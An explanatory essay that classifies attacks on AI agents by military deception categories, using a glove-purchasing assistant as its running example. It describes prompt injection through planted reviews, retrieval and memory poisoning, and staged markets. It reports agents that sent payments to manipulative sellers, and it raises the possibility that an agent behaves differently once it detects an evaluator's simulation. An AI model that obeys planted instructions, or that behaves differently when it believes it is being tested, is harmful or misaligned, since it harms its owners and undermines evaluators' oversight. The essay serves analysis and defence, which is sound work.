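# Classifying attacks on AI agents with military deception categories

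## What is an AI agent, and how can its view of the world be manipulated?

Armed forces and intelligence services sort deception into kinds, such as hiding what is real, showing what is false, and drawing attention away with a feint or a decoy. They made these categories for human opponents, but the categories also apply to attacks on AI agents. An AI agent is a language model, or a system built on one, that observes, plans and acts through tools over many steps. A false web page can lead an agent to spend money badly, much as a false troop movement can lead a commander to send reserves to the wrong place. Classifying attacks this way may also reveal kinds of deception that testers and defenders have overlooked. No published study appears to make the full comparison, so most of the classification is this reference's own. Where a classification comes from a cited author, the text names that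 author.

### The agent's cycle

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, defines an agent as software that interacts with its environment, receives information and takes self-directed actions toward a goal someone else has set. For example, a company could create a purchasing assistant by connecting a language model to a web browser, an email account, the warehouse stock database and an ordering system, and telling it to keep the warehouse supplied with protective gloves at a good price.

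One morning the stock count falls below the reorder level. The assistant first observes by querying the database, searching for suppliers and opening several of their pages. It then interprets what it has read, working out whether a price covers a pair or a box and whether a safety certificate applies to the glove on offer. It draws on memory, perhaps a note from March that one supplier delivered late, and adds new notes. It decides on a supplier and a quantity. Finally it acts by placing the order, and the supplier's confirmation gives it new text to observe.

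A program around the model pastes each new item into one long text, called the context, which the model reads before each step. When the model's output calls for a tool, the program runs the tool and pastes in the result. Instructions from the company and sentences from a supplier's website therefore end up in the same text. The program can label which is which, but *AgentLSD* (Golinelli, Drago et al., 2026), a study of agents that do security work, points out that such labels mark only a formal boundary. The model still has to infer from the meaning of the words which parts carry authority.

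This cycle resembles the loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting that John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, used to describe a fighter pilot's decisions. *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (Schneier on Security, 2025), an essay by Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, applies the loop to AI agents and lists risks at every step, from doctored inputs at "observe" to hijacked tool calls at "act". For Boyd's pilots, getting inside an opponent's loop meant acting faster than the opponent could. Schneier and Raghavan argue that an attacker gets inside an agent's loop more literally, by supplying its observations. Acting faster doesn't protect the agent from this, and may leave it less time to check anything.

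*AI Agent Traps*, a Google DeepMind paper by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, classifies attacks a little differently, by whether they target the agent's perception, its reasoning, its memory and learning, or its action. It adds two classes for attacks on groups of agents and on the human overseer. The cycle used here has a separate step for memory because a false entry can sit unused for months before it affects a purchase.

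### How outside information gets in

Deception planners use the word conduit for a path by which information reaches the target. The purchasing assistant has at least eight.

| Conduit | What the assistant receives | Who outside the company can influence it |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages and search results | Prices, product claims, customer reviews | Suppliers, reviewers, anyone able to push a page up the rankings |
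| Documents | Invoices, specification sheets, certificates | Suppliers and forgers |
| Messages | Offers and replies from sellers or their agents | Anyone who has the address |
| Tool results | Delivery status, exchange rates, stock counts | Operators of outside services, or an intruder |
| Tool descriptions | Text explaining what each tool does | Developers of third-party tools |
| Retrieved documents | Purchasing rules, lists of approved suppliers | Anyone whose files the company adds to its collection |
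| Memory entries | The assistant's notes on earlier orders | Suppliers, indirectly, through what the assistant chooses to note |
| Images and sensors | Product photographs, barcode scans | Suppliers, who take the photographs and print the labels |

Outsiders can reach some of an agent's information sources far more easily than others. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) rates the risk highest for agents that pick third-party tools by their descriptions or use document collections that accept contributions from users. It rates web search as a moderate risk and closed systems with a fixed set of connections as a lower one. The paper also describes a trade-off, because developers have agents defer to outside sources so that the model invents less, and attackers exploit that deference.

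### Terms for the attacks

Prompt injection is text placed in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. For instance, a planted review on a glove supplier's page might tell any purchasing software to buy another brand. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026) tests almost the same attack, adding one malicious review to a product's genuine ones to recommend a particular alternative. The attack counts as a success only if the agent buys that alternative. Vassilev and colleagues trace the weakness to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions, and compare it to SQL injection, a decades-old attack that slips database commands into a web form.

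How often injection works depends heavily on the model and on what counts as success. In the procurement trials of *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), attack text in industrial input documents succeeded 62.8% of the time, and 74% of the time when the aim was to falsify the output. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) reports no successes against three models, in 15 attempts each, when the attacker controlled the invoices that a restocking agent processed. However, the test counted only orders above 10,000 units, so an attack that inflated an order to 9,000 units would have counted as a failure. In another scenario from the same benchmark, the attacker controlled one answer in a supplier's security questionnaire. One of the three models, Gemini, gave the supplier a passing score in 7 of 15 attempts, while the other two never did.

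Much misleading text contains no instructions. A supplier, for example, can claim a certificate it never earned and leave the assistant to draw the conclusion. Golinelli and colleagues distinguish such text from text that gives instructions. Their term "adversarial task contamination" covers any planted artifact that leaves the task unchanged, including false evidence that contains no instructions. Their example is a forged log entry that marks a security problem as fixed so that an agent drops its investigation. A filter that looks for commands would miss such an entry.

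Experiments with buying and selling agents show this difference. Microsoft Research's *Magentic Marketplace*, a synthetic market with 100 customers and 300 businesses, exposed customers' agents to injected instructions and to simpler sales tactics such as fake awards and reviews. Under injection, GPT-4o and two small open models sent every payment to the manipulative seller. The fake awards and reviews increased the two small models' payments to dishonest sellers, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted both kinds of manipulation. *AgentLAB* (2026) spread persuasive wording across search results and product pages. Shopping agents that had picked nearly the cheapest option on clean pages then chose options two to three times as expensive.

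Agents have become better at resisting injected commands since then, but this resistance does not extend to every kind of lie. In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues (2026) note that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to the earlier market's injections. They set up a small coffee-bean market in which the seller valued each bean at $4 and the buyer at $8, so any price in between benefited both. When GPT-5.1 traded against itself for 1,000 rounds, every deal was good for both sides. When the buyer told odd, invented stories, the seller accepted some prices below its cost. The stories that worked on selling agents included a treaty capping the price of beans and payment software that could not go above a certain sum. Huang and colleagues suspect that safety training does not cover such stories because few humans would believe them.

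An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a model misclassifies it or misbehaves. For example, a supplier might alter a product photograph in a way that a person wouldn't notice but that makes the assistant's image model classify a thin glove as cut-resistant.

Poisoning means planting false or harmful entries where a system will later draw on them. In retrieval poisoning, the entry is planted in the document collection that an agent searches. For example, a supplier might get a file into the company's shared folder that falsely says purchasing rules favour the supplier's gloves. In memory poisoning, the entry ends up in the agent's own stored notes. A supplier might write that a rival's last shipment failed inspection, and the assistant's note of that claim could bias it against the rival months later. Franklin and colleagues stress that an agent may treat a planted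 document as established fact, and that a poisoned memory can look harmless until a particular later task retrieves it. The NIST glossary limits "poisoning attacks" to interference with training, whereas Franklin and colleagues also apply the word to retrieval and memory. This report uses the wider sense.

Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it on behalf of its owner or an evaluator, as when the company hires people to pose as dishonest suppliers and see whether the assistant overpays. A honeypot is a fake computer system or resource set up to attract, delay or expose an intruder. For example, the company might run a dummy supplier-payments server that the purchasing assistant never needs, so any login would suggest a break-in.

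### Attacks on the model and attacks on what it is shown

Vassilev and colleagues also classify attackers by what they control. An attacker with model control can change the model's parameters (or weights), the numbers set during training. One with training data control can add or alter some of the material the model learns from. Resource control is more limited. It lets an attacker change documents or web pages that the model will process while it is running. A supplier who edits its own product page needs only resource control.

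Zhan and colleagues put this last situation in a formula. Let A be the agent, q the request, and e what the agent's tools would return if nobody interfered. The adversary chooses an alteration τ such that

A(q, τ(e)) ≠ A(q, e).

The agent and the request are the same on both sides of the formula, and only the surroundings differ. The adversary in this model cannot access the agent's weights, its internal state or its developer's instructions. The formula is broader than military deception because it requires only that the response change. Military deception also requires that the change benefit the deceiver.

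Attacks on what the agent is shown are the main concern here because they are the closest match to deceiving a commander. A deceiver in war manipulates the reports, sightings and signals that reach the opponent's headquarters but doesn't alter the commander's brain. Training-time attacks are closer to corrupting the officer's schooling. Schneier and Raghavan warn that an attacker could poison training data and exploit the result years later. Retrieval and memory poisoning fall between the two, since the planted entry persists from one task to the next but doesn't change the model's weights, and an owner who finds the entry can delete it.

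An attacker can also mislead an agent without tampering with any page or document. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), agents run a simulated online business for a year, and some of the simulated suppliers bargain normally and charge for the full order but schedule only part of it for delivery. No message shows both the ordered and delivered quantities, so the agent has to compare its own orders with the warehouse count to notice the shortfall. In the published example, GPT-5.5 never made that comparison. It placed 17 orders with short-delivery suppliers over the year. Claude Opus 4.6 asked the supplier in that example for a quote once and ordered nothing from it.

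### Who builds a staged environment

The short-delivery supplier falsifies one fact in an otherwise consistent business. A deceiver can also fabricate most of what an agent sees. The significance of such a staged environment depends on who built it, and three kinds of builder come up repeatedly in the research.

An attacker may build a false environment around an honest agent. For a purchasing assistant, this could be a false market in which one fraudster controls the supplier pages, reviews and price-comparison service, and all of them agree. Zhan and colleagues model this threat with POTEMKIN, a test harness that sits between an agent and its tools and rewrites the tools' results before the agent receives them. It is named after the sham villages of Russian legend.

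A defender may build a false environment around an attacking agent. If a hostile agent broke into the glove company's network, the company would want it to spend its time on fake servers and fake passwords. In *Perry* (2025), about 90% of the commands from an attacking Claude 3.7 Sonnet went to such decoys. Attackers can adapt, and *Rouxii* (2026) tests what happens when an attacking agent receives advice on how to recognise honeypots.

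The third builder is an evaluator, who wants to know how an agent behaves before anyone relies on it. Evaluators use environments such as *Magentic Marketplace*, *E-Commerce Bench*, and Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulated vending-machine business that Andon Labs designed and that includes adversarial suppliers. These staged environments protect real customers and money from the agent's mistakes, but they can still deceive the agent about whether its actions have real consequences.

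In practice the roles overlap, because researchers who study attackers' environments have to build them themselves. POTEMKIN is an evaluator's tool that imitates an attacker, and so are the traps that Golinelli and colleagues add to security puzzles without changing the correct solution. What counts as a good result still depends on the builder's purpose. An honest agent that sees through an attacker's false market has protected its owner, while a hostile agent that sees through a honeypot has beaten the defence. An agent that sees through an evaluator's simulation may behave differently from how it would with real money, and the evaluator may not notice.

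## Which categories of deception do armed forces and intelligence services use?

Military planners designing a false environment start with what they want the opponent to do, work back to what the opponent must believe, and only then choose what the opponent will see.

### Planning backwards from an action

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Military Deception* (2012), written for all the US services, defines military deception as deliberately misleading an adversary's decision makers so that the adversary acts, or fails to act, in a way that helps the deceiver's mission. The US Army field manual *Army Support to Military Deception* (2019) uses the same definition. By this standard, a false report fails if the enemy commander believes it but behaves no differently.

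The manual has a term for each link in the planning chain. The deception goal is what the deceiver's own side will gain, for example a decisive advantage for the main attack along a route called Axis Montana. The deception objective is what the enemy must do to make that possible. In the manual's example, the enemy must keep its armoured reserve out of the way until 36 hours after the attack begins. The deception target is the person with authority over that decision, here the general who controls the reserve. The desired perception is what the general must believe to leave the tanks where they are, perhaps that the real attack will come farther south.

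The deception story describes the whole false situation. Planners write it from the opponent's point of view, so it reads like an estimate by the opponent's intelligence staff. They stage events that produce observables, which are signs the opponent can detect, such as a column of vehicles driving south or a rise in radio traffic. An observable has no effect unless it enters a conduit, a channel that carries information to the target. Most conduits contain filters, which are people or systems that combine, summarise or slant the information along the way. Planners must also deal with competing observables, which contradict the story. If the story points south but engineers are building real fuel depots in the north, planners can conceal the depots, disable the conduit that would report them, or accept the risk.

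The Joint Chiefs of Staff reduce the chain to three questions: what the target will see, what the target will think, and what the target will do. What the target sees may not lead it to think what the deceiver intended. *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception* (Daniel, Herbig and colleagues, 1980), a study for the CIA, distinguishes five possible outcomes for a signal. The target may receive it and read it as intended, receive a garbled version, misread it, dismiss it, or never receive it. The deceiver must also allow time for the signal to pass through every filter before the target has to decide.

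In Army doctrine, deception in support of operations security surrounds real activities with false or confusing signs to make them harder for foreign intelligence services to interpret. It doesn't aim to prompt a specific action. It is similar to denial, which keeps information from an opponent through means such as secrecy, concealment or jamming. Deception gives the opponent a wrong or confused picture, though, whereas denial may only leave them ignorant.

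Definitions differ on whether hiding something counts as deception. Daniel and colleagues put secret-keeping and camouflage, which they call cover, at the core of every deception, because every deceiver has some truth to protect. The U.S. Army classes camouflage and concealment as security and survival measures, though it says they also help to protect a deception story.

Soviet theorists based their planning on reflexive control, an idea that the mathematician Vladimir Lefebvre developed in the 1960s. It means giving opponents information chosen so that their own reasoning leads them to the decision the controller wants. The controller therefore needs a model of how the opponents decide. Reflexive control is broader than deception because the information can be true, and a real threat may work as well as a forged order.

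### Six ways to distort what the target perceives

Bell and Whaley (1982), in *Cheating and Deception*, identify six tactics for making a target believe what the planner wants. Three hide something real and three show something false. J. Bowyer Bell studied insurgencies, and Barton Whaley collected historical cases of deception. They worked out the scheme in Dublin in the summer of 1979, after concluding that only stage magicians had tried to explain how deception works in general. The war stories that follow are mostly as Bell and Whaley tell them.

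Masking makes the real thing blend into its surroundings or escape notice. A noisy Soviet submarine once sailed from Murmansk to Cuba directly beneath a merchant ship, which hid its sound from American listening devices for some time.

Repackaging makes a real thing look like something else. In the First World War, the Royal Navy hid guns inside the collapsible deckhouses and lifeboats of shabby tramp steamers, known as Q-boats. After a torpedo hit one Q-boat, part of its crew rowed away, pretending to panic. When the German submarine surfaced about 300 yards away to finish off the ship, the Q-boat's hidden guns sank it.

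Dazzling means confusing the target about the details of something it already knows is there. In 1944 General Patton's planners could not hide from the Germans that the US Third Army was moving north to relieve Bastogne, because the radio traffic alone would reveal the move. So they sent movement orders to five "Third Armies", only one of which was real.

Mimicking, the first of the showing tactics, copies one or more features of something real. In August 1914, about 20,000 German soldiers at the Belgian fortress of Liège wore the badges of five corps and passed for a force of some 150,000. The Belgians withdrew their infantry from outside the fortress, although it was about as large as the actual German force.

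Inventing means creating something that didn't exist before. In 1943 British planners dressed a corpse as an officer, gave it false papers and let it wash ashore in Spain. The papers pointed away from Sicily, the real target of the coming invasion. Daniel and colleagues write that Hitler initialled the German intelligence report on the papers and changed his orders immediately afterwards.

Decoying offers the target an alternative that draws attention away from the real thing. Bell and Whaley usually illustrate it with a football player who looks left and runs right. General Sherman did the same in his advance on Atlanta in 1864. The Confederates knew that he depended on a single railway line, but he could strike to the left or right of it. In every engagement but one, he surprised them about where he would attack.

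A deceiver rarely needs to copy or conceal every characteristic of an object. Bell and Whaley advise using as few as will work, as when a soldier raises a hat on a stick to draw fire. They also list five impressions that a ruse can leave. The target may not notice the object at all, or may take it for something harmless (a Q-boat), desirable (the Trojan horse), unappealing or dangerous. A planner can prepare an illusion but can't guarantee that the target will accept it.

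In their 1982 text, Bell and Whaley claim that all showing involves hiding, but that hiding "almost never involves showing". A dummy tank, for example, works only while its builder conceals that it is a dummy. Their scheme is reputed to hold that every deception both hides and shows, but that claim appears only in Bell's introduction to the 1991 edition. The two versions differ over what counts as showing. A camouflage net over a tank makes a passing pilot see what looks like an empty field. The net shows something if any false picture counts as showing, but not if showing requires putting a false object on display.

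Bell and Whaley recommend sorting cases by first asking whether the deceiver intends to hide or to show, but they put some of their own cases in more than one category. They call the Q-boat repackaging in one chapter and mimicking in the next. In *Macbeth*, soldiers carry branches from Birnam Wood to the castle at Dunsinane. Bell and Whaley class these soldiers as masked while nobody has noticed them, and as dazzling once the wood visibly starts to move. Classifying a ruse in this scheme therefore requires judging its main purpose at a given moment, and careful people can disagree about that.

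### Feints, demonstrations, ruses and displays

US doctrine also has a more practical list, which sorts deceptions by what the deceiver does in the field. The Joint Chiefs of Staff name four techniques, and the Army manual gives their definitions:

- A feint is an attack that makes contact with the enemy in order to mislead the enemy about where or when the main attack will come.
- A demonstration is a show of force without contact, in an area where the deceiver isn't seeking a decision.
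- A ruse is a trick that usually exposes false information to the enemy's intelligence system on purpose.
- A display is a static portrayal of a force, an activity or a piece of equipment, meant for the enemy's visual observation.

A feint involves contact with the enemy, while a demonstration does not. A brigade makes a feint if it attacks a bridge that its commander does not plan to cross in force, and a demonstration if it gathers within sight of the bridge but never opens fire. A feint puts troops at risk, but the defenders have to respond because the attack is real, whatever they suspect about its purpose.

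The German offensive of May 1940 comes close to a feint on an enormous scale. German troops did attack Holland and Belgium, and the British and French massed their forces to meet them. Daniel and colleagues recount that Hitler had convinced the Allies the main attack would come there, while the primary offensive was far to the south at Sedan.

An earlier example of a display dates from October 1914, when Winston Churchill, then in charge of the Royal Navy, ordered shipyards to make ten merchant ships look like battleships, mostly with wood and canvas. Anchored at the Scapa Flow naval base, they were displays in the doctrinal sense. Bell and Whaley classify the fleet as mimicking, with elements of decoying and dazzling. In May 1915 a German submarine in the Aegean torpedoed another dummy, a former liner made to look like the battle cruiser *Tiger*. Its gun turrets floated away as it sank,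 whereas real ones would have weighed 100 tons.

The two American publications use different terms. The U.S. Army calls the four techniques "tactics" and adds a fifth, diversion, which is anything that draws the enemy's attention and forces away from the main operation. A feint can do that, so diversion describes a purpose more than a separate form. The Army manual reserves the word "techniques" for nine smaller devices, including making a force's signatures stronger or weaker, overloading enemy sensors with false indicators, secretly substituting the false for the real, and letting the enemy think that valuable information has leaked through carelessness.

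### Confusion or false certainty

Daniel and colleagues distinguish two types of deception. One leaves the target unsure what to believe, and the other convinces the target of something false. A feint or a planted document can do either.

Ambiguity-increasing deception presents the target with several threats, each of which must be plausible and too serious to ignore. The target may then delay a decision while waiting for better information, or spread forces thinly to cover every possibility. Plan Bodyguard, which protected the Normandy invasion of June 1944, included false threats to Scandinavia, other parts of France, Italy and the eastern Mediterranean. The Germans found some of these more plausible than others, but together they helped to keep forces in Norway and the Balkans that Germany needed more urgently in France.

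Ambiguity-decreasing deception makes one wrong alternative attractive, so that the target concentrates on it. Daniel and colleagues call this type "misleading". Their clearest example is the German attack on the Soviet Union in June 1941. Germany could not hide its build-up along the border, so it presented the troops as part of an exercise linked to an invasion of Britain. Stalin also expected an ultimatum before any attack. That expectation seems to have begun as an international rumour, which Hitler noticed and encouraged. Dozens of clues to the real plan reached Moscow, but Stalin apparently dismissed them as Allied provocation.

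The two types of deception, creating confusion and creating false certainty, are the ends of a scale. Operation Fortitude South presented the Normandy landings as a preliminary to a larger invasion at the Pas de Calais. Daniel and colleagues estimate that just before D-Day it had moved the Germans about three quarters of the way from confusion to false certainty. They were fairly confident that the main invasion would come at Calais but still kept troops along the rest of the coast. An attempt to create false certainty may end up creating only doubt if the target resists the false alternative or puts off the decision.

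In his earlier book *Stratagem*, Whaley (1969) recommends building this slide into the plan. He considers the most elegant plan to be one that offers the opponent two alternatives and makes the wrong one more attractive. Its weakness is that an opponent who ignores the bait will probably prepare for the real attack. Whaley therefore recommends adding a third alternative, so that an opponent who ignores the bait still has to guess between the other two.

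According to the U.S. Army, confusion tends to work on decision makers who are indecisive or avoid risk, while false certainty tends to work on strong-minded ones who accept risk. Creating false certainty also takes more preparation, because the deceiver needs to know in detail what the target believes and how information reaches the target.

### Maxims about what makes deception work

The Army manual also lists maxims from an earlier study, *Deception Maxims: Fact and Folklore*. The best known, Magruder's principle, holds that it is generally easier to maintain a target's existing belief than to change it. It is named after John Magruder, a Confederate general in the American Civil War who encouraged his opponent, George McClellan, to keep overestimating the size of the army he faced. In 1944 the Allies learned from reconnaissance and intercepted messages that Hitler and his advisers expected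 an invasion at the Pas de Calais, and Fortitude South reinforced that expectation.

Daniel and colleagues found many more successful deceptions that played on a target's expectations than deceptions that reversed them, though they give no count. They add that historians can't easily tell what a deception contributed when it played on expectations, because a target who already held the false belief might have kept it without any help. Two experienced planners, one at Allied headquarters in 1944 and one a German general writing in 1950, wrote advice on how to deceive, and Daniel and colleagues were surprised that neither mentioned using the target's predispositions.

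A deceiver can reverse a belief, as the British did with the corpse. Sicily was the obvious next target in 1943, so the Allies had to persuade the Germans to expect an attack elsewhere. Daniel and colleagues relate this success to experiments in which people changed their minds most readily when they received a lot of contradictory information at once or within a short time. People tend to fall back on what they already believe when they have no decision to make or are rushing to make one. Those under moderate pressure, with time to weigh the alternatives, are the most willing to consider evidence against their view, so a deceiver who needs to change a belief has the best chance with them.

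The manual describes two weaknesses in human information processing that a deceiver can exploit. People tend to generalise from a small sample, so a few observables may be enough to lead a target to a conclusion. They are also susceptible to conditioning. They stop reacting to a signal that keeps recurring without consequence, and they often miss a large change that happens in small steps.

Conditioning by repetition exploits the second weakness. Egypt mobilised its reservists 23 times before it attacked Israel in 1973, and one source had given so many false dates for the war that nobody believed the correct one. In February 1942 three German warships left Brest and escaped up the English Channel while German transmitters jammed British radar. According to the U.S. Army, the Germans had jammed the radar at the same time every day until the operators blamed atmospheric conditions. The British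 scientist R. V. Jones, whom Daniel and colleagues quote, remembered the jamming growing gradually stronger until the radar was almost useless. Both accounts describe conditioning, but the Army's depends on an unchanging routine and Jones's on a slow change in what seems normal.

Authors disagree about whether a deceiver can use the same trick again. The Army manual advises saving deception assets for high-stakes moments, on the view that an asset loses its value after one use. Bell and Whaley call it a stubborn myth that the same trick can't work twice, even on the same victim. The answer may depend on the kind of trick. A network of double agents is worth little once the enemy knows about it. Sherman's opponents knew he was choosing between left and right, but they still couldn't tell which he would pick next.

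Jones's dilemma, named after the same R. V. Jones, is that deception becomes harder as the target gains more conduits, or ways to check the real situation, but more convincing as the deceiver controls more of them. In wartime England, the British controlled almost everything the Germans could learn, because they had turned the whole German spy network and German air reconnaissance was declining. In the Mediterranean, independent German agents kept sending back observations and hearsay, which made deception less precise and less predictable. Additional sources therefore hamper a deceiver when they are outside the deceiver's control, and a target gains little from sources that the deceiver runs.

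A target with few sources also judges them less strictly. The Germans relied heavily on their agents in England partly because they had few other sources, and the British officers running those agents noticed that the Germans forgave glaring mistakes. The Allied planner of 1944 nevertheless insisted that an enemy would never react to information from one source unless at least one other confirmed it.

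The confirming information can be largely true. One deception expert cited by Daniel and colleagues estimated that a good deception story should be 80 to 90% true. The target can then check most of the details and find them correct. Under the manual's economy rule, planners should likewise use no more falsehoods than the story needs, because each one gives a competing observable something to contradict.

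Finally, a deceiver needs feedback, or information about how the target is responding. During the Second World War, German messages decoded by Britain's Ultra programme confirmed that German troops were staying in Norway, where the Allies wanted them. After D-Day, the Allies could see that the Germans still expected a second landing at Calais, and kept the story going for nearly two months. Without feedback, a deceiver can't tell whether to continue, adjust the story or stop. Relying on feedback also exposes the deceiver to counterdeception, since a target who notices the trick can fake its reactions.

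### How strong is the historical evidence?

Much of the confidence in these maxims comes from case studies. Whaley assembled more than 100 of them, covering battles and campaigns from 1914 to 1968. He concludes that deceivers almost always succeed, however skilled their victims are at deception themselves. Britain, for example, had a long record of deceiving Germany, but it kept expecting a German invasion for over a year after Hitler had cancelled the plan.

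Whaley's way of finding cases makes this success rate hard to interpret. Only six of the cases were already labelled as deception when he found them. About halfway through the research, he made it a rule of thumb to look closely for deception wherever a source reported surprise. This finds deceptions that worked, but can miss attempts that the enemy never noticed, or noticed and ignored, because they produce no surprise and may leave little trace in the histories. Whaley also finished the book shortly before Britain and the United States began to open their secret files on wartime deception, so he had to infer many plans from their results.

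Daniel and colleagues also conclude that deception almost always benefits those who try it. They build on Whaley's work and on many of the same operations, so their study isn't an independent check. They do report a clear failure from 1943, when the Allies pretended to be about to invade France, partly to draw the German air force into battles that would weaken it. German intelligence judged that Britain lacked the forces for an invasion, and the air force stayed away. For Fortitude the following year, only 35 to 40 divisions were available for a Channel crossing, and the British invented a force twice that size.

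The size of a deception's effect is uncertain even in famous successes. Daniel and colleagues separate three aims: to change what the target believes, to change what the target does, and to benefit from the change. Historians often call a deception successful once it has achieved the first aim, although the deceiver wanted the third. R. F. Hesketh, who reported on his own deception group's work in Fortitude, warned against claiming too much, recalling Aesop's fly, which sat on a chariot's axle and took credit for the dust.

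One small survey examined ten windfalls, cases in which an opponent's apparent secrets unexpectedly fell into someone's hands. Five were plants, and the recipients believed all of them. The other five were genuine, and the recipients rejected four as too blatant to be real. The manual describes a similar mistake by Belgian authorities, who captured genuine German attack plans from an aircraft after a forced landing and took them for a trick. The manual's lesson is that people trust information more when they have worked for it. Ten cases can't establish a rate, though, and a genuine windfall is less likely to become well known if its finder quietly believed it.

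The historical record is good evidence that capable, suspicious people fall for deception, and it shows in detail how. But it can't show how likely a given deception is to work.

### How the lists fit together

The lists describe different aspects of deception, so they don't compete. Bell and Whaley describe the mechanism by which the deceiver distorts what the target perceives. The four techniques describe the form of the deceiver's activity. Daniel and colleagues describe the effect on the target's mind, and the planning chain connects that effect to an action. The maxims describe the conditions for success.

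Every list can therefore classify the same deception, and its category on one list doesn't determine its category on the others. For example, Plan Bodyguard and Fortitude South both invented invasions that nobody intended to carry out, but much of Bodyguard gave the Germans more possibilities to consider, while Fortitude South pushed them towards a single wrong answer.

The axes aren't completely independent. Dazzling blurs what the target knows, so it nearly always increases ambiguity. A display can hardly work on a target who has no way to see it. Most combinations are still possible, though, and an analyst who records only one axis will miss differences on the others.

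The table places Fortitude South on each axis. The placement by effect comes from Daniel and colleagues. The U.S. Army uses the Normandy deception to illustrate Magruder's principle and the value of feedback. The placements by mechanism and form are inferences from the published definitions, and so is the arrangement of the lists as axes.

| Axis | Question | Categories | Fortitude South, 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|
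| Mechanism | How does the deceiver distort what the target perceives? | Hiding: masking, repackaging, dazzling. Showing: mimicking, inventing, decoying | Mainly inventing, through a force that largely didn't exist |
| Form | What does the deceiver do? | Feint, demonstration, ruse, display | Displays of troop concentrations; ruses through agents' reports and rumours |
| Effect | What state of mind does the target end up in? | Ambiguity-increasing, ambiguity-decreasing | About three quarters of the way to false certainty |
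| Planning | Which action does the deceiver want, and what leads the target to it? | Goal, objective, target, desired perception, story, observables, conduits, filters | Objective: keep German forces at Calais. Story: Normandy is only a preliminary attack |
| Conditions | What makes success more likely? | Existing beliefs, conditioning, limits of information processing, control of conduits, feedback | Hitler already expected Calais; the British controlled the German agents and read German codes |

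## Can categories made for human commanders be applied to machines?

Every target in the historical cases was a person with expectations that a deceiver could confirm or overturn. The Allies, for example, confirmed Hitler's expectation that they would land at Calais. Nobody has shown that an AI purchasing assistant has expectations in that sense, so it is unclear whether anyone can deceive it.

### Does deception need a believer?

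*Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) notes that psychologists usually define deception as fostering or maintaining a false belief in another mind. By that definition, a system without beliefs can't be deceived, though it can malfunction. Rowe (2004) raised a similar problem in *A Model of Deception during Cyber-Attacks on Information Systems*, writing that deception "would seem to need a thinking person to fool". Rowe, a computer scientist at the US Naval Postgraduate School, had built a fake web directory whose random file names and military photographs tempted spies to see secret connections where none existed, but a program that merely copies files would see no connections.

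The functional reply leaves belief out of the definition of deception and requires only that false input change the target's decision in a way the deceiver can predict and use. Liu and colleagues note that computer science had to widen the definition to cover machines "incapable of belief", and point to Bell and Whaley's wording, "the distortion of perceived reality", which doesn't mention belief. Military doctrine also leans this way, because its test of a deception is what the target does. Pilots have long released flares to draw off heat-seeking missiles, and they call the flares decoys without assuming that missiles have beliefs.

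The functional reply, however, is too broad. A malformed file that crashes the company's ordering system also changes what the system does, predictably and perhaps to a rival's benefit, but nobody would call the crash a deception. A narrower test is whether the target's response would have made sense for its task if the false input had been true. If so, the attack worked through the falsehood and counts as deception. Buying the gloves would have been reasonable if the forged safety certificate had been genuine, but crashing would not be a reasonable response to a malformed file even if everything in it were true. This test was devised for this reference. It counts a missile chasing a flare as deceived, which seems acceptable because the test makes it possible to classify attacks without settling what machines believe.

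Some of the military lists apply to machines better than others. The six tactics and the four field techniques describe what the deceiver does, so applying them requires no assumption about the target's mind. Confusion and false certainty are states of mind, but in an agent they can stand for patterns of behaviour. A confused assistant might keep requesting quotes or split its order among suppliers, while a falsely certain one would place a single large order with the wrong firm. The maxims apply least well, because the evidence for them comes from human psychology and human wars. Magruder's principle might hold for language models, but the behaviour of German generals in 1944 isn't evidence that it does.

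### The injected command as a forged order

Prompt injection is hard to classify because it need not involve a false claim about the product. A planted review instructing purchasing software to buy another brand may contain no false statement about gloves. The closest military equivalent is a forged order. For example, an enemy signaller might imitate headquarters and tell a battalion to withdraw. The battalion may be right about the terrain and the enemy's strength and wrong only about who sent the order. Rowe and Rothstein (2004), in *Two Taxonomies of Deception for Attacks on Information Systems*, class impersonators who transmit orders to enemy troops as a modern form of ruse. They also regard most attacks on computer systems as ruses, similar to getting soldiers into a fortress in disguise.

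The comparison holds only if the model mistakes the source of a command. If it recognises that a stranger wrote the command and obeys anyway, that is a failure of discipline. The model's output looks the same in both cases, so Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined what happens inside the model. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in the different labels that mark a user's message, a tool's result, the model's own reasoning and so on. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the model's internal activity which label a passage carried. Because the words were the same each time, the probe could learn only the effect of the label.

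Ye and colleagues tried the probe on a short conversation about gardening. With correct labels, it gave the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The average was 83% with no labels and 85% when the whole conversation carried the user's label. The model's internal state followed the style of the text and hardly responded to the label. They also measured this confusion in 1,000 attacks that used planted commands to try to make agents leak data. The attacks succeeded 2% of the time where confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

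That correlation has another possible explanation, since text that sounds more like a user may also be a clearer command. This is less able to explain the result of a related attack that imitated the model's own reasoning, where rewording the planted text to remove the imitated style but keep its argument cut the success rate from 61% to 10%. The comparison with a forged order requires only that the model have an internal state that tracks the apparent speaker and helps predict whether the agent will obey. These results show such a state, though they don't show that the model holds beliefs about who is speaking.

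From here on, an injected command counts as deception about the source of a message. It belongs under mimicking because it copies the manner of someone whose instructions the agent follows. Rowe and Rothstein's account supports calling it a ruse, while placing it under mimicking is an inference from Bell and Whaley's definition. If the command also contains a false claim about the world, that claim is classified separately. A seller who openly asks for an order in their own name deceives nobody, even if a badly designed agent complies.

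### Rowe's classification for computer systems

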